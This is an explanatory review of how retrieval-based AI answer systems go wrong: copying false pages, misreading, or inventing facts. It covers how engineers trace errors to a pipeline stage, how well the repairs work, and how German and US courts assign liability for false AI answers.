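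| How the model treats the pages | Copied errors | True updates refused | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every page | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Rejects 50% of false pages and 3% of true ones | 50 | 27 | 77 |
| Rejects 80% of false pages and 15% of true ones | 20 | 135 | 155 |
| Rejects every page | 0 | 900 | 900 |

A little scepticism helps. More scepticism removes another 30 copied errors but adds 108 refusals of true updates, which makes the system worse than if it had accepted every page. An audit that used only false pages would not count those refusals, and would rank a system that rejects every page first.

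The general rule is simple. Let *w* be the share of conflicting pages that are wrong, *f* the share of wrong pages that the model rejects and *t* the share of right pages that it rejects. Scepticism reduces the total number of errors only if

*f* / *t* > (1 − *w*) / *w*

Here *w* is 0.1, so the model must be more than nine times as likely to reject a false page as a true one. It is about 17 times as likely under the milder policy, which is enough, but only about five times as likely under the stricter one.

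The best policy depends on the questions. If half the conflicting pages are false, as might happen with rumours about a war, accepting every page gives 500 wrong answers, the milder policy 265 and the stricter policy 175. A policy that rejects too many pages for questions about opening hours may accept too many for questions about Ukraine.

The right choice also depends on whether the fact can change. A bridge's opening year is fixed, so a newer page has no advantage over older training data. If a model's training data strongly supports 1931 and the page gives 1913, there is some reason to doubt the page. A weight limit can change at any time, so the system should normally follow the newer page. The argument that a model will overrule newer sources is therefore strong for weight limits, popes and prices, but fairly weak for history.

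The example favours scepticism by assuming that the system's memory is right whenever the page is wrong. It also counts all errors equally, although a driver whose lorry is over a new weight limit has more to lose than a reader who gets the wrong opening year.

### Naming the source, showing disagreement or declining

Instead of repeating a page's claim as fact or overruling it, a system can name the source in the sentence, as in "According to a local history site, Castle Bridge opened in 1913." That sentence is true even though the date is wrong, and the reader learns where the date came from without clicking a link. If a system had attributed Thomas Germain's first-place ranking to his own website, it would have misled very few people.

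Naming the source works less well when readers don't recognize the name or are misled by it. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT had cited an article from the Russian state outlet RT through a copy on an Azerbaijani website. Naming that website would not have revealed that the article came from RT. In late 2024, an answer could have accurately attributed bixonimania to a peer-reviewed dermatology study, and the attribution would have made the answer more convincing. Maristany de las Casas recommends that companies either block outlets attributed to the Russian state or label them with their origin and ownership. Such labels would give readers more information than a name alone.

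When sources conflict, the system can report the disagreement. For the bridge, it could write that the local history site gives 1913 and the county's records give 1931. It should add that the records are more reliable, because a bare list of positions can make a false claim look respectable. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda sites presented them among "conflicting reports", and the Overviews that treated a conspiracy theory as a debate had the same problem. In a data void, all the pages a system finds may come from one side, leaving it no disagreement to report.

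A model can also report a conflict between a page and its memory, as the largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested sometimes did. This is probably the most useful reply for a reader, since it repeats the page without endorsing it and shows the reader what to check. But it makes answers longer, and people would soon learn to ignore the warnings if a model flagged every small discrepancy.

The last option is to decline. "I found only one page about this contest, written by the winner" would have been a good answer to the hot-dog question. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines show a warning when a query falls into a data void and pass the warning on to chatbots connected to them. But a system that declines too readily is useless for minor local facts, which often appear on only one page. For example, the local history site may be the only website that records when Castle Bridge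 opened, and most of its dates are right.

Naming the source takes only a few words, so a system could do it whenever a claim depends on a single page. Declining to answer makes most sense when the only source has an obvious interest in the answer, or when acting on a false answer could hurt someone. Overruling a page from memory alone is hardest to justify, except for facts that can't have changed. Even then, the system should include the page's claim in its answer.

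### What would settle the matter

Part of the disagreement is about numbers that nobody has published. Researchers could measure *f* and *t* by testing current products on a mix of false pages and true updates newer than the model's training data. The two sets would have to be equally surprising, or the test would mostly measure how models react to surprise. The remaining number, *w*, depends on what people ask and which pages the search returns. Companies could estimate it by checking a random sample of cases where a retrieved page and the model's memory disagree.

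Whether naming a source is enough depends on how readers respond to it. An experiment could show one group a false claim, such as "Castle Bridge opened in 1913", a second group the same sentence with a link, and a third group a version that begins "According to a local history site". If the third group were no more doubtful than the first, the case for simply reporting sources would be much weaker. The experiment should also include true claims, to test whether naming the source makes people doubt true and false claims equally.

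Investigators could compare subjects on which the Pravda network has published heavily with similar subjects it has ignored, choosing subjects with about the same number of reliable pages. If chatbots repeated falsehoods equally often on both, the shortage of reliable pages would be the better explanation. If they repeated falsehoods more often on the subjects the network had covered, its publishing would be having an effect of its own. Running the same questions with search switched off, on models trained before and after the network expanded, would show whether the models had learned any of its claims in training.

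## Whether the cause of an error can be found, and which repair it calls for

When a company learns that its answer system has misdated Castle Bridge, it can change the search, the way the system splits pages into passages, the model's instructions or the list of trusted sites. Many engineers think that each error begins at one stage, and that finding this stage shows what to fix. Others reply that the stages affect one another, so attributing an error to a single stage can lead to the wrong repair.

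### Following an answer through the system

The engineers' usual method is a cascade, a series of checks that stops at the first one the system fails. It starts with an answer that someone knows to be wrong, and asks:

1. Did the collection of documents hold the right answer?
2. Did the search retrieve it?
3. Did it reach the model?
4. Did the model use it?

*RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) automates these checks for 2,556 questions about news articles. The dataset lists the sentences needed to answer each question. If the articles don't contain the answer, the only acceptable reply is "insufficient information", and the tool labels any other reply "missing content". It then sets aside replies in the wrong format. It attributes a remaining error to the search if fewer than 70% of the listed sentences are among the candidate passages, and to the ranking if at least 70% are among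 them but fewer than 70% reach the model. If all the listed sentences reach the model, it attributes the error to the model. A judge model sorts the other errors, for example into incomplete answers and answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "France" for "Paris".

Tian and colleagues chose a 70% threshold because systems often answer correctly from partial evidence, but any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. If the search misses one of three sentences needed to answer a question, the tool attributes the error to the search, but if it misses one of four, the search passes.

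In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) sort errors into 16 types across four stages: cutting pages into passages, retrieving passages, reranking them and writing the answer. In one cutting error, a passage explained that "the country" faces the ocean where most typhoons form, but the word "Philippines" was in a different passage. When a user asked why the Philippines has so many typhoons, the search missed the explanation. In a reranking error, irrelevant passages that mentioned New York led the model to write that a company traded on the New York Stock Exchange. In a writing error, the model wrote that a healthy patient had a history of Parkinson's disease.

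Their program traces an error backwards through the cascade. It attributes the error to the model if enough of the right passages reached the model, and to reranking if reranking dropped them. Otherwise, a judge model checks whether the question's main concepts appear in the passages the right document was split into. If they do, the program attributes the error to the search. If they don't, it attributes the error to the splitting.

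### Whether the source is true

Both methods compare the system's answer with an answer key and assume that the documents are correct. Leung and colleagues exclude "faults in the corpus". *A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering*, an essay from the research organisation TAIRC, objects that a benefits assistant that searches an outdated manual perfectly is still wrong.

The bridge example shows what the omission does to a diagnosis. Suppose that the answer key gives the correct year, 1931:

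| Answer | What happened | What the cascade blames |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | A page in the collection gives 1931, but the search found only pages about paint and weight limits | The search |
| 1928 | The search found the right page, but the system cut off the sentence about the opening | The cutting of passages |
| 1928 | The model received the sentences about both the approval and the opening | The model |
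| 1898 | The search found only a page about the bridge in Stanmouth | The search |
| 1913 | The local history page is the only one with an opening date, and it is wrong | A gap in the collection |

The cascade gives a useful diagnosis for the first four answers. For 1913, it correctly finds that the collection lacks the right year but misses that the collection also contains a wrong one. An engineer might then tell the model to decline when it lacks information, but that would not help because the model has a page that appears to answer the question.

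The diagnosis is worse if the county's records are also in the collection but the search returned only the local history page. The cascade then attributes the error to the search, and the engineer may increase the number of pages it returns. The model would then receive both dates and might still choose the wrong one. If the answer key also came from the local history page, the wrong date would be marked correct and the cascade would never start.

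Once an answer is known to be wrong, an investigator should first check whether the model received a passage that makes the same false statement about the same thing. This adds little work, since the right answer has already been established and the investigator only has to look for the wrong one in the passages. If it is there, faithful repetition is the likely cause, although only a test that removes or edits the passage can show that the model relied on it. The investigator should then check whether the collection also held a correct page. If it did, the system could have chosen a better source. If it did not, someone has to correct the faulty page or add a correct one.

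### How far the labels can be trusted

Leung and colleagues compared their program's classifications of 377 errors with those of human annotators who had read all the intermediate results. The two agreed on the stage for 57.8% of the errors and on the detailed type for 40.3%. The program attributed 122 errors to the model, but the annotators agreed on only 62 of these and attributed 40 of the rest to the search.

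Although the program's labels were unreliable for single answers, they were good enough to show where most of the trouble was. The program attributed most of the cutting errors to passages that had lost their context, and most of the search errors to missed passages. After the researchers started cutting at sentence boundaries and gave the model more passages, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534.

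*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers further evidence for the engineers' view. The researchers trained a model to read a failed run of a research agent, judge whether the agent had enough evidence, name the type of error and find the first bad step. The system keeps everything before that step and applies a matching repair, such as rewriting a query or reasoning again from the same documents. Across three agent designs and two underlying models, it repaired 12% to 23% of failed runs, compared with 7% to 17% for rerunning the agent. It did better in all six combinations, though some of the repairs only reformatted an answer that was already right. The researchers also used an answer key to select the failed runs, which a live system doesn't have.

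The main evidence against single labels is that repairing one stage changes the errors at the next. In Leung and colleagues' experiment, errors attributed to the three earlier stages fell from 560 to 246. Errors attributed to the model rose from 272 to 288, and those labelled as fabricated content rose from 34 to 53, although the researchers had not changed the model. Some questions that had failed in the search probably now reached the model and failed there, but the program's labelling mistakes could also explain a change of this size.

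Tian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an expert compared passages that overlapped by 200 tokens with passages that did not overlap. The two designs had almost the same accuracy, but without overlap the search found more of the evidence and the ranking then dropped more of it. The expert concluded that the design without overlap needed a better ranking step, which would not have been clear from the accuracy figures alone.

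Labelling only the first fault also hides inventions. Leung and colleagues found that fabricated content was relatively rare, at 34 of the original 832 errors, compared with 178 misinterpretations. However, they attributed 229 errors to missed retrieval, and they note that a model may fill such gaps with made-up information. An invented 1941 would count as a search error if the search had missed the page with the right year, so the 34 errors do not include every invention.

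Part of the disagreement is about what "the cause" means. The answer 1941 appeared only because the search missed a page and the model guessed. A better search would have produced the right year, while a more cautious model would have given no year. Blaming the search makes sense for a team that wants more right answers, but a team that mainly wants fewer false ones could change the model instead. *A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering* recommends recording the earliest visible break and its later effects. For this error, the entry might read "search missed the page, model guessed, citation added to the page about paint", which would be useful to both teams.

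### Faults planted at a known step

People who label errors can also be wrong about the cause, so agreement with them is an imperfect test. AgenticRAG-FP, a benchmark from August 2026, avoids this problem by creating the errors. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) take a run in which an agent answers a question through several searches, damage the results of one search, and let the agent continue from there. If the final answer is wrong, they test whether each diagnostic method can identify the damaged step.

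In one example, the question asks for the president of a new country that set up a commission with the birth country of a man called Satyo Husodo. The agent's first search leads to Indonesia, the second to East Timor and the third to the president, Francisco Guterres. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the second set of results, and the agent ended by saying that it could not find the president's name. Four methods then tried to locate the fault:

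- A coverage rule blamed the first step. It picks the earliest step whose documents contain too few words of the correct final answer.
- A judge model that read the whole run blamed the third step.
- A third method repaired one step at a time, kept all the later results and asked for a new answer. It correctly blamed the second step.
- A fourth method also repaired one step at a time, but let the agent redo everything after it. It blamed the first step.

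The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 and questions that needed three searches. The faults were fairly visible ones, such as empty or irrelevant results. The table shows how often each method found the damaged step in the runs that failed:

| Method | First step (43 runs) | Second step (36 runs) | Third step (21 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Judge model | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
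| Repairing one step, keeping the rest | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Always blaming the first step | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The coverage rule's score of 0.91 does not measure skill, because the rule attributed 96% of all failures to the first step. The early results of a multi-step search rarely contain the final answer, so they almost always look deficient. Pothuru and colleagues took the idea for the rule from Doctor-RAG, but Doctor-RAG uses a trained model, so the result is weak evidence about that system's performance.

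In a second experiment, the researchers changed one fact in documents that otherwise remained relevant, which is closer to the problem of a bad page. When they changed the second step, the coverage rule again scored 0.00. The judge model scored 0.49, repairing one step and keeping the rest scored 0.59, and redoing everything after the repair scored 0.14. With only 51 runs, the difference between 0.49 and 0.59 could easily be due to chance. All four methods received the correct answer to the question, so they had an advantage over an investigator who only suspects something is wrong.

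Another weakness of the two repair methods is that they try the earliest step first and stop as soon as the answer is right, even though an agent may get it right by luck on a second attempt. In the experiments by Jiao and colleagues, simply rerunning failed agents fixed up to a sixth of the failures. Pothuru and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to rerun the agent without any repair to measure how often this happens.

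The second experiment also shows that a false source can cause errors that do not look like copying. The agent still answered correctly in 350 of the 527 runs with a changed fact, often because it could search again and find an undamaged document. It repeated the false value in 60 runs and failed in some other way in 117, sometimes by giving no answer. An auditor who searched the documents for the agent's wrong answers would therefore have missed most of these failures. Some would look like inventions, although the agent may have started from a false statement that it had read correctly.

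### Whether the passages are enough to answer

A system in live use has no answer key, so it can't check whether the right answer reached the model, but it can check whether the passages contain some answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. By design, that answer can be wrong, because the system has to apply the test without knowing the correct one. If the question is when Castle Bridge in Elmford opened, a page that says it opened in 1913 is sufficient even if the date is wrong. A page about the bridge's paint is insufficient, as is one that gives an opening date without making clear which Castle Bridge it means.

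A judge model given this definition agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues then tested models from 2024, all since replaced, on three sets of questions. The models gave some wrong answers even when the context was sufficient, so a perfect search would not have removed every error. When the context was insufficient, they often guessed. Some models declined fewer questions when given documents. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents but only 18.6% with them.

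The models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context, mostly because they had learned the answer in training or could fill a small gap. Declining all such questions would have lost those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and had the model decline when the combined score was low. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%.

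Telling a model to decline when its sources lack the answer is less reliable when one of those sources contains a false answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small open models this instruction and asked them the same questions with different passages. When no passage contained the answer, the models answered at most 1% of the questions. When one of the five passages contained a false answer, they answered 41.6% on average. For example, Setiawan changed the singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer in a passage about a song, and the passage still read naturally.

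Setiawan also tested a version that asked the model the same question without passages and declined if the two answers conflicted. This cut the replies to misleading passages to 13.3%, but the models then declined about half of the questions they had previously answered correctly from good passages. Overruling a source from memory can therefore block correct answers, though larger models might do better, since these small ones had little stored knowledge to check against.

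Across all versions of the test, 59.6% of the replies to misleading passages repeated the false answer, 36.2% gave some other wrong answer and 4.3% were right. Copying was much more common here than in AgenticRAG-FP, which is not surprising because Setiawan's models could not search again and no other passage contained the answer.

### Matching repairs to causes

For confabulation, the natural repairs are to decline to answer when the retrieved passages lack an answer and to check each claim against them before showing it to the user. Either repair would keep the invented year, 1941, from reaching the user. A better search may help the user more, because it could find the right year.

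Misreading calls for clearer passages or a model that reads them better. Cutting pages at sentence or section boundaries would help keep the bridge's approval and opening in the same passage, and adding the page's title to every passage could show that a date belongs to Stanmouth. The model's reading is harder to repair, because the model already has the evidence. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) traces how evidence moves through a model's internal computation and finds that right answers draw on the evidence in a deeper and more distributed way than wrong ones. The researchers used this difference to detect errors and intervene while the model was answering, which requires access to the model's internals.

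Giving the model more text does not reliably fix misreading. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) tested a small, old model on 500 questions and recorded whether the answer survived each stage. With the smallest passages, cutting and filtering the pages destroyed the answers to 23 questions before the search began, compared with three questions for the largest passages. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the share of prompts that contained the answer from 69.9% to 79.6%, but the share of exactly correct replies fell from 45.5% to 36.7%.

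Muthyam suggests that the extra text distracted the model. A simpler explanation may be that some of the longest prompts lost part of the question, which came after the passages. The system cut off prompts after 512 tokens, and prompts with five passages averaged 470.

When an error comes from a bad page, it can be repaired by choosing better sources or correcting the page. Claim checking doesn't help, because the page supports the claim. Choosing better sources helps only if the system can find a correct one. Correcting the page removes the error there, but the company that runs the answer system rarely controls the page, and copies elsewhere on the web may still contain the error.

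### What each repair could remove from 100 errors

Suppose a company has correctly diagnosed 100 wrong answers. The numbers are invented:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Invented, after the search missed a correct page | 20 |
| Invented, with no correct page available | 10 |
| Misread from a clear passage | 25 |
| Misread from a passage that had lost necessary words | 15 |
| Copied from a bad page, with a correct page available | 18 |
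| Copied from a bad page, with no correct page available | 12 |

If each repair worked perfectly, it could remove at most this many:

| Repair | False answers removed | Right answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Declining when the passages are insufficient | 45 | 0 |
| Checking claims and deleting unsupported ones | 70 | 0 |
| Better search and better-cut passages | 35 | 35 |
| Better reading by the model | 25 | 25 |
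| Choosing better sources | 18 | 18 |
| Correcting the bad pages | 30 | 30 |

Claim checking removes more false answers than any other repair, but it leaves all 30 copied ones and produces no right answers. Improving the search, the passages and the reading, and correcting the bad pages, would together produce 90 right answers. The system can at best decline to answer the other ten questions.

The limits in the table add up to 223 because the repairs overlap. Declining and claim checking together remove at most 70 errors, rather than the 115 their limits add up to, because claim checking already catches every error that declining would. The best repair also depends on the mix of errors. If 80 of the 100 errors were copies, claim checking could remove at most 20. A company that used a program as inaccurate as the one Leung and colleagues tested could easily misjudge the mix and choose a repair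 that would remove few errors.

The effects of repairs often overlap in real systems. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) measured three changes to a search system separately. The gains added up to a predicted 47% improvement in a score for finding and ranking the right documents, but a system with all three changes improved by only 17%. In 17 combinations of changes, the real gain fell short of the predicted one by between 7% and 72%, with a median of 41%. One likely reason is that several changes filtered out the same irrelevant passages. Gains in faithfulness came closer to adding up, so pairs of repairs may not all overlap to the same extent.

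### What happened when researchers repaired answers

Real repairs also damage some correct answers. In an August 2026 experiment described in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) took 916 answers that a detector had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims. A checking model compared each claim with the source and selected 3,014 for repair. The researchers tried deleting these claims, replacing them with text from the source, and having a model rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a second check, the system fell back on a simpler repair.

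One source said that a woman could receive 15 years in prison, and the answer added that police had arrested her on March 26. Deleting the whole sentence also removed the correct part about her possible prison term. Rewriting it as "She could face 15 years in prison" kept that part and removed the unsupported date.

Three judge models then decided whether each answer still contained anything unsupported. The share that did fell by the following number of percentage points:

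| Repair | Text kept | Qwen judge | Llama judge | Gemma judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 64% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 75% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 80% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

The same rewritten answers showed a gain of 28 points under one judge and 1.5 under another. The Gemma judge had faulted 99% of the original answers, and a single fault was enough to fail an answer, so a large improvement was unlikely. It also faulted 97.7% of the 176 answers that human annotators had marked as clean, while the other two judges faulted about three-quarters of them. None of the judges reliably measured how many errors remained, but all three ranked the repairs in the same order.

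That ranking doesn't show which repair is best for readers. Deletion scores highest partly because a shorter answer contains less that could be marked wrong. Keeping more text doesn't always help either. In one case, the system replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about its menu, and this counted in its favor on the measure of text kept. The researchers did not test whether people found the repaired answers useful.

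The repairs also changed 83.5% of the answers people had marked as clean. Mulakkayala and colleagues attribute this to the checking model, which flagged far too many claims. Of the flagged claims they could compare with the human annotations, only 40% contained anything people had marked as unsupported. Some of the other flags may have been right, since the annotators could have missed errors, but a company using this system would have to accept many unnecessary edits.

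Like the cascades, the experiment treated the sources as correct. If a page wrongly gave 1913 and an answer correctly gave 1931 from memory, a perfect checker of this kind would flag 1931, and the system might replace it with 1913.

### Records needed for a diagnosis

An investigator can answer the questions in the cascade only if the system saved what happened at each stage. *A Failure Taxonomy for Source-Grounded Question Answering* lists many of the necessary records, including the version of the document collection, the passages cut from each document and the results before reranking. For the bridge, the investigator would need:

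| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| The question and every query the system made from it | A query left out Elmford |
| A dated copy of each page | The page gave 1913 at the time, even if someone has since corrected it |
| All the search results, including discarded ones | The search found the county's records and the ranking dropped them |
| Each passage and its place on the page | The system cut off the sentence about the opening |
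| The exact text the model received | A length limit removed a passage or part of the question |
| Model version, instructions and settings | Whether the same error occurs when the investigator repeats the run |
| Every summary, draft and automatic edit | A checker changed 1931 to 1913 |

Researchers who study these failures have also lacked records they needed. Pothuru and colleagues did not save enough detail about each step of their experiment with changed facts to measure how often a false fact altered the agent's later searches. Mulakkayala and colleagues trained ten versions of their detector, two of which gave no usable results. They did not keep those two models, so they can no longer find out why.

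Even a complete set of records can't show whether the local history page was right. Whoever checks that should add the result to the file, so that the next investigator doesn't treat 1913 as the correct answer.

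## Who is responsible for a false answer

A person harmed by a false answer usually wants it removed, and may want compensation, whether the system invented the statement or copied it. The company that operates the system has more reason to care which it was, because whoever wrote a copied statement could share the blame.

Suppose an answer system falsely tells users that the firm that repaired Castle Bridge cheated the county. One view is that the answer is the operator's own statement, whatever caused the error. Google argues that its system only passes on what others wrote, and that users can follow the links and check. A third view is that responsibility depends on the cause. If the system invented the accusation, the operator alone is responsible, but if it accurately reported a false page, the operator shares responsibility with whoever wrote the page.

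Most of the German courts that have ruled on false answers treat them as the operator's own statements. US law comes closer to making responsibility depend on whether the system confabulated the answer or repeated a bad source.

### The Munich judgment

In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of an online bookshop and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It added that the shop lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, often changed its name and ignored letters. A search six days later produced a similar answer, which also mentioned unexpected bills for business listings or "premium" packages, sent after supposed telephone calls that many people couldn't remember.

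The shop belongs to a Munich publishing house, which sued Google together with a subsidiary. On 28 May, the Munich regional court ruled mostly in their favour (LG München I, 2026). The Overviews had confused the publishers with other companies. The first source they listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies or claimed that they kept changing names.

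The court observed that the claim about telephone calls evidently came from the law firm's article, which was about someone else. That makes the claim a misreading, like giving the Castle Bridge in Elmford the opening date of the one in Stanmouth. PPC Land, a marketing news site, nevertheless treats this part of the judgment as a finding of fabrication. The court didn't have to distinguish misreading from invention, because the linked pages did not support the claim in either case.

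German law lets a victim demand that an "interferer" (*Störer*) stop violating the victim's rights, even if the interferer is not at fault. Someone who causes the violation is a direct interferer, and someone who only contributes to it is an indirect one. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled in 2018 that a search engine that lists other people's pages is an indirect interferer and has to act only once it receives specific notice of an obvious violation.

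LG München I classed Google as a direct interferer because the Overviews answered the question in new wording, with headings and advice that appeared in none of the sources, and because only Google could influence the algorithms. The 2018 ruling had spared search engines from checking pages in advance because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges found that this reasoning didn't extend to Overviews, since people can find their way around the internet with a list of links.

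Google also argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court rejected this argument, comparing Google to newspapers, which are liable for a false front-page headline even if readers could learn the truth inside the paper. It found that the Overviews made sense on their own and contained no indication that they might be unreliable. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

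The order is an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating eight groups of claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It awards no damages. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* reports that Google plans to appeal and said the case was about "specific and narrow errors". An appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court and end there, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice doesn't hear appeals in interim proceedings. It could hear the dispute only if the parties also litigated it in ordinary proceedings.

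### Whether an accurate copy would have been treated alike

The publishers' case was a mix-up, so the court did not have to decide what happens when an Overview accurately repeats a false page. Only some of its reasons would apply to one:

| Reason for holding Google directly liable | The mixed-up companies | An accurate copy of a false page |
|---|---|---|
| The Overview used its own words and structure | Applies | Applies if the Overview rewords the page |
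| No linked page made the claims | Applies | Does not apply |
| Google could have compared the answer with its sources | Applies | Would not reveal the error |
| People can use the internet without Overviews | Applies | Applies |
| The victims could not sue the authors of the linked pages | Applies | Does not apply |

The judgment leaves unclear whether Google would do better with an accurate copy. The court gave particular weight to the absence of the claims from the linked pages, which might suggest that it would. But LG München I also held Google responsible after accepting that some of the Overview's claims might have come from customer reviews. Google had produced reviews complaining about unfriendly service and about subscriptions that customers had paid for but not received. The court reasoned that Google had made the claims its own by formulating new statements that did not appear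 word for word in the reviews.

On this reasoning, Google would probably also lose if an Overview accurately paraphrased a false page. The outcome is less certain for a direct quotation that names its author, because the Federal Court of Justice has told lower courts to be cautious about finding that someone has adopted another person's content as their own, and the Munich judgment repeats that warning. Google might therefore not be directly liable for an answer such as "A reviewer on a ratings site writes that the firm cheated the county", although it could still have to remove the answer after a complaint.

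### How other German courts have ruled

Two German regional courts had already considered liability for false AI answers in September 2025. The Frankfurt court accepted that a false Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business under competition law, but it dismissed the claim because, according to PPC Land, the Overview in question was not false. The Hamburg court issued an order over a statement by Grok, the chatbot on the platform X (LG Hamburg (2025)). Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the statement as a fabrication and the legal basis as personality rights, which protect reputation.

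On 12 May 2026, the higher regional court in Hamm decided a case about a company's own chatbot. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued a cosmetic clinic whose two directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". When asked whether the two men were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes. It also gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. Neither man had completed specialist training, and the clinic's website had never claimed otherwise.

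The clinic argued that it was not responsible because nobody could establish the cause. The error might have come from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or a combination of these. The judges held that the cause did not matter, because the clinic had chosen to use the chatbot and could control what it told patients. The clinic proved this control after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter that stopped such answers.

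The website did mention specialist titles held by other doctors who worked or had worked there. The chatbot may have misread a true statement about a colleague or invented the titles. The clinic was liable in either case. The court left open whether it would have decided differently if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question, which is how some of NewsGuard's prompts work.

The Hamm judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), by the law firm CMS, lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the judgment consistent with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian decision from 2024. The tribunal in that case held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds, although another page of the airline's website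 gave the correct rule.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled in Google's favor (LG Berlin II, 2026). A perfume company had sued because AI Overviews and AI Mode named its brands when users asked for cheaper imitations. The judges found that an ordinary user sees the AI text as a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create its own content. They also found that Google does not influence which sources an answer uses.

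That finding about sources is hard to reconcile with Google's decision in 2024 to limit satire and user-generated content in Overviews after the advice about rocks and glue. But the Berlin case was about trade marks, and nobody claimed that the answers were false. The question under trade mark law was whether Google had used the brands in its own commercial communication, which is narrower than whether it had made a statement. The law firm SKW Schwarz notes that the texts largely kept to the content of the ordinary results. Both judgments would therefore fit a rule that makes the operator liable when it misreads sources but not when it reports them accurately, although neither court adopted such a rule.

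In September 2026 the regional court in Aachen followed the Munich court. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), Google's AI Mode had told users that a doctor, a former professor at a university hospital, had a criminal conviction that in fact belonged to another former professor. The doctor complained on the day he learned of the answer, and Google replied that it would take no action. He sent a lawyer's letter in mid-September, and the court issued an interim injunction less than four weeks after his first complaint.

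The Aachen judges said that Google could easily have checked the answer by entering the doctor's objections into its own AI, which would have detected the error. That may well have worked in this case, but it is unreliable as a general method, because a model that withdraws any statement someone objects to would also withdraw true ones. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is a better test for a mix-up.

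### Section 230 and the rule on repeating a libel

In the United States, a lawsuit over a false answer could depend on whether the system invented the statement or copied it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The protection does not cover information that the service helped to create or develop. In a 2008 case about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, a federal appeals court held that a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

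Applied to the false claim that the repair firm cheated the county, the test would probably give these results:

| How the accusation got into the answer | Operator's argument under Section 230 |
|---|---|
| The system invented it | Very weak, since nobody else provided it |
| The system misread a page about another firm | Weak, since the page did not accuse this firm |
| The system reworded a false page accurately | Disputed |
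| The system quoted a false page and named it | Strong |

When an AI system rewords a page, its operator can argue that the system changed only the wording and that the accusation that makes the text unlawful came from the page. Opponents can reply that the system helped to create the information by writing a new sentence. The operator's argument fits the Roommates.com test better, because new wording adds little to the harm. In the Munich judgment, by contrast, new wording was one of the main reasons for liability.

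If a model learned a false accusation from a bad page in training, the operator could argue that someone else provided it. But the operator would have to identify the page and show that the claim came from there, which is very hard to do for a large model.

If Section 230 doesn't apply, copying a source accurately is not a general defence to defamation. Under the common law, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is as liable as the person who first made it, even if they name their source. A newspaper that prints "According to a local history site, the firm cheated the county" can't defend itself by proving that the site contained those words. There are exceptions, such as fair reports of court proceedings. Section 230 removes this liability for much online copying. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the Supreme Court of California held that Section 230 protected a woman who had reposted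 another person's article.

A claimant who overcomes a Section 230 defence must still show that the operator was at fault. A private person must usually prove at least negligence, while a public figure must prove that the operator knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The cause of the error also affects fault, since relying on a respected newspaper is less careless than relying on an anonymous post. Whatever the cause, an operator that keeps showing an answer after receiving proof that it is false has a much weaker defence.

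Two lawsuits against Google from 2025 involve the easier kinds of cases. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued over a claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. According to Wolf River, none of the pages cited in the Overview said that it was a defendant. If so, the error resembles the mix-up in Munich, and Google can hardly attribute the accusation to another author.

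In the other suit, filed in Delaware, the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's models falsely accused him of sexual assault and cited sources that did not exist. If he is right, the models confabulated the accusation, and no other author shares responsibility for it. Neither suit tests who is responsible when a system accurately rewords a false page.

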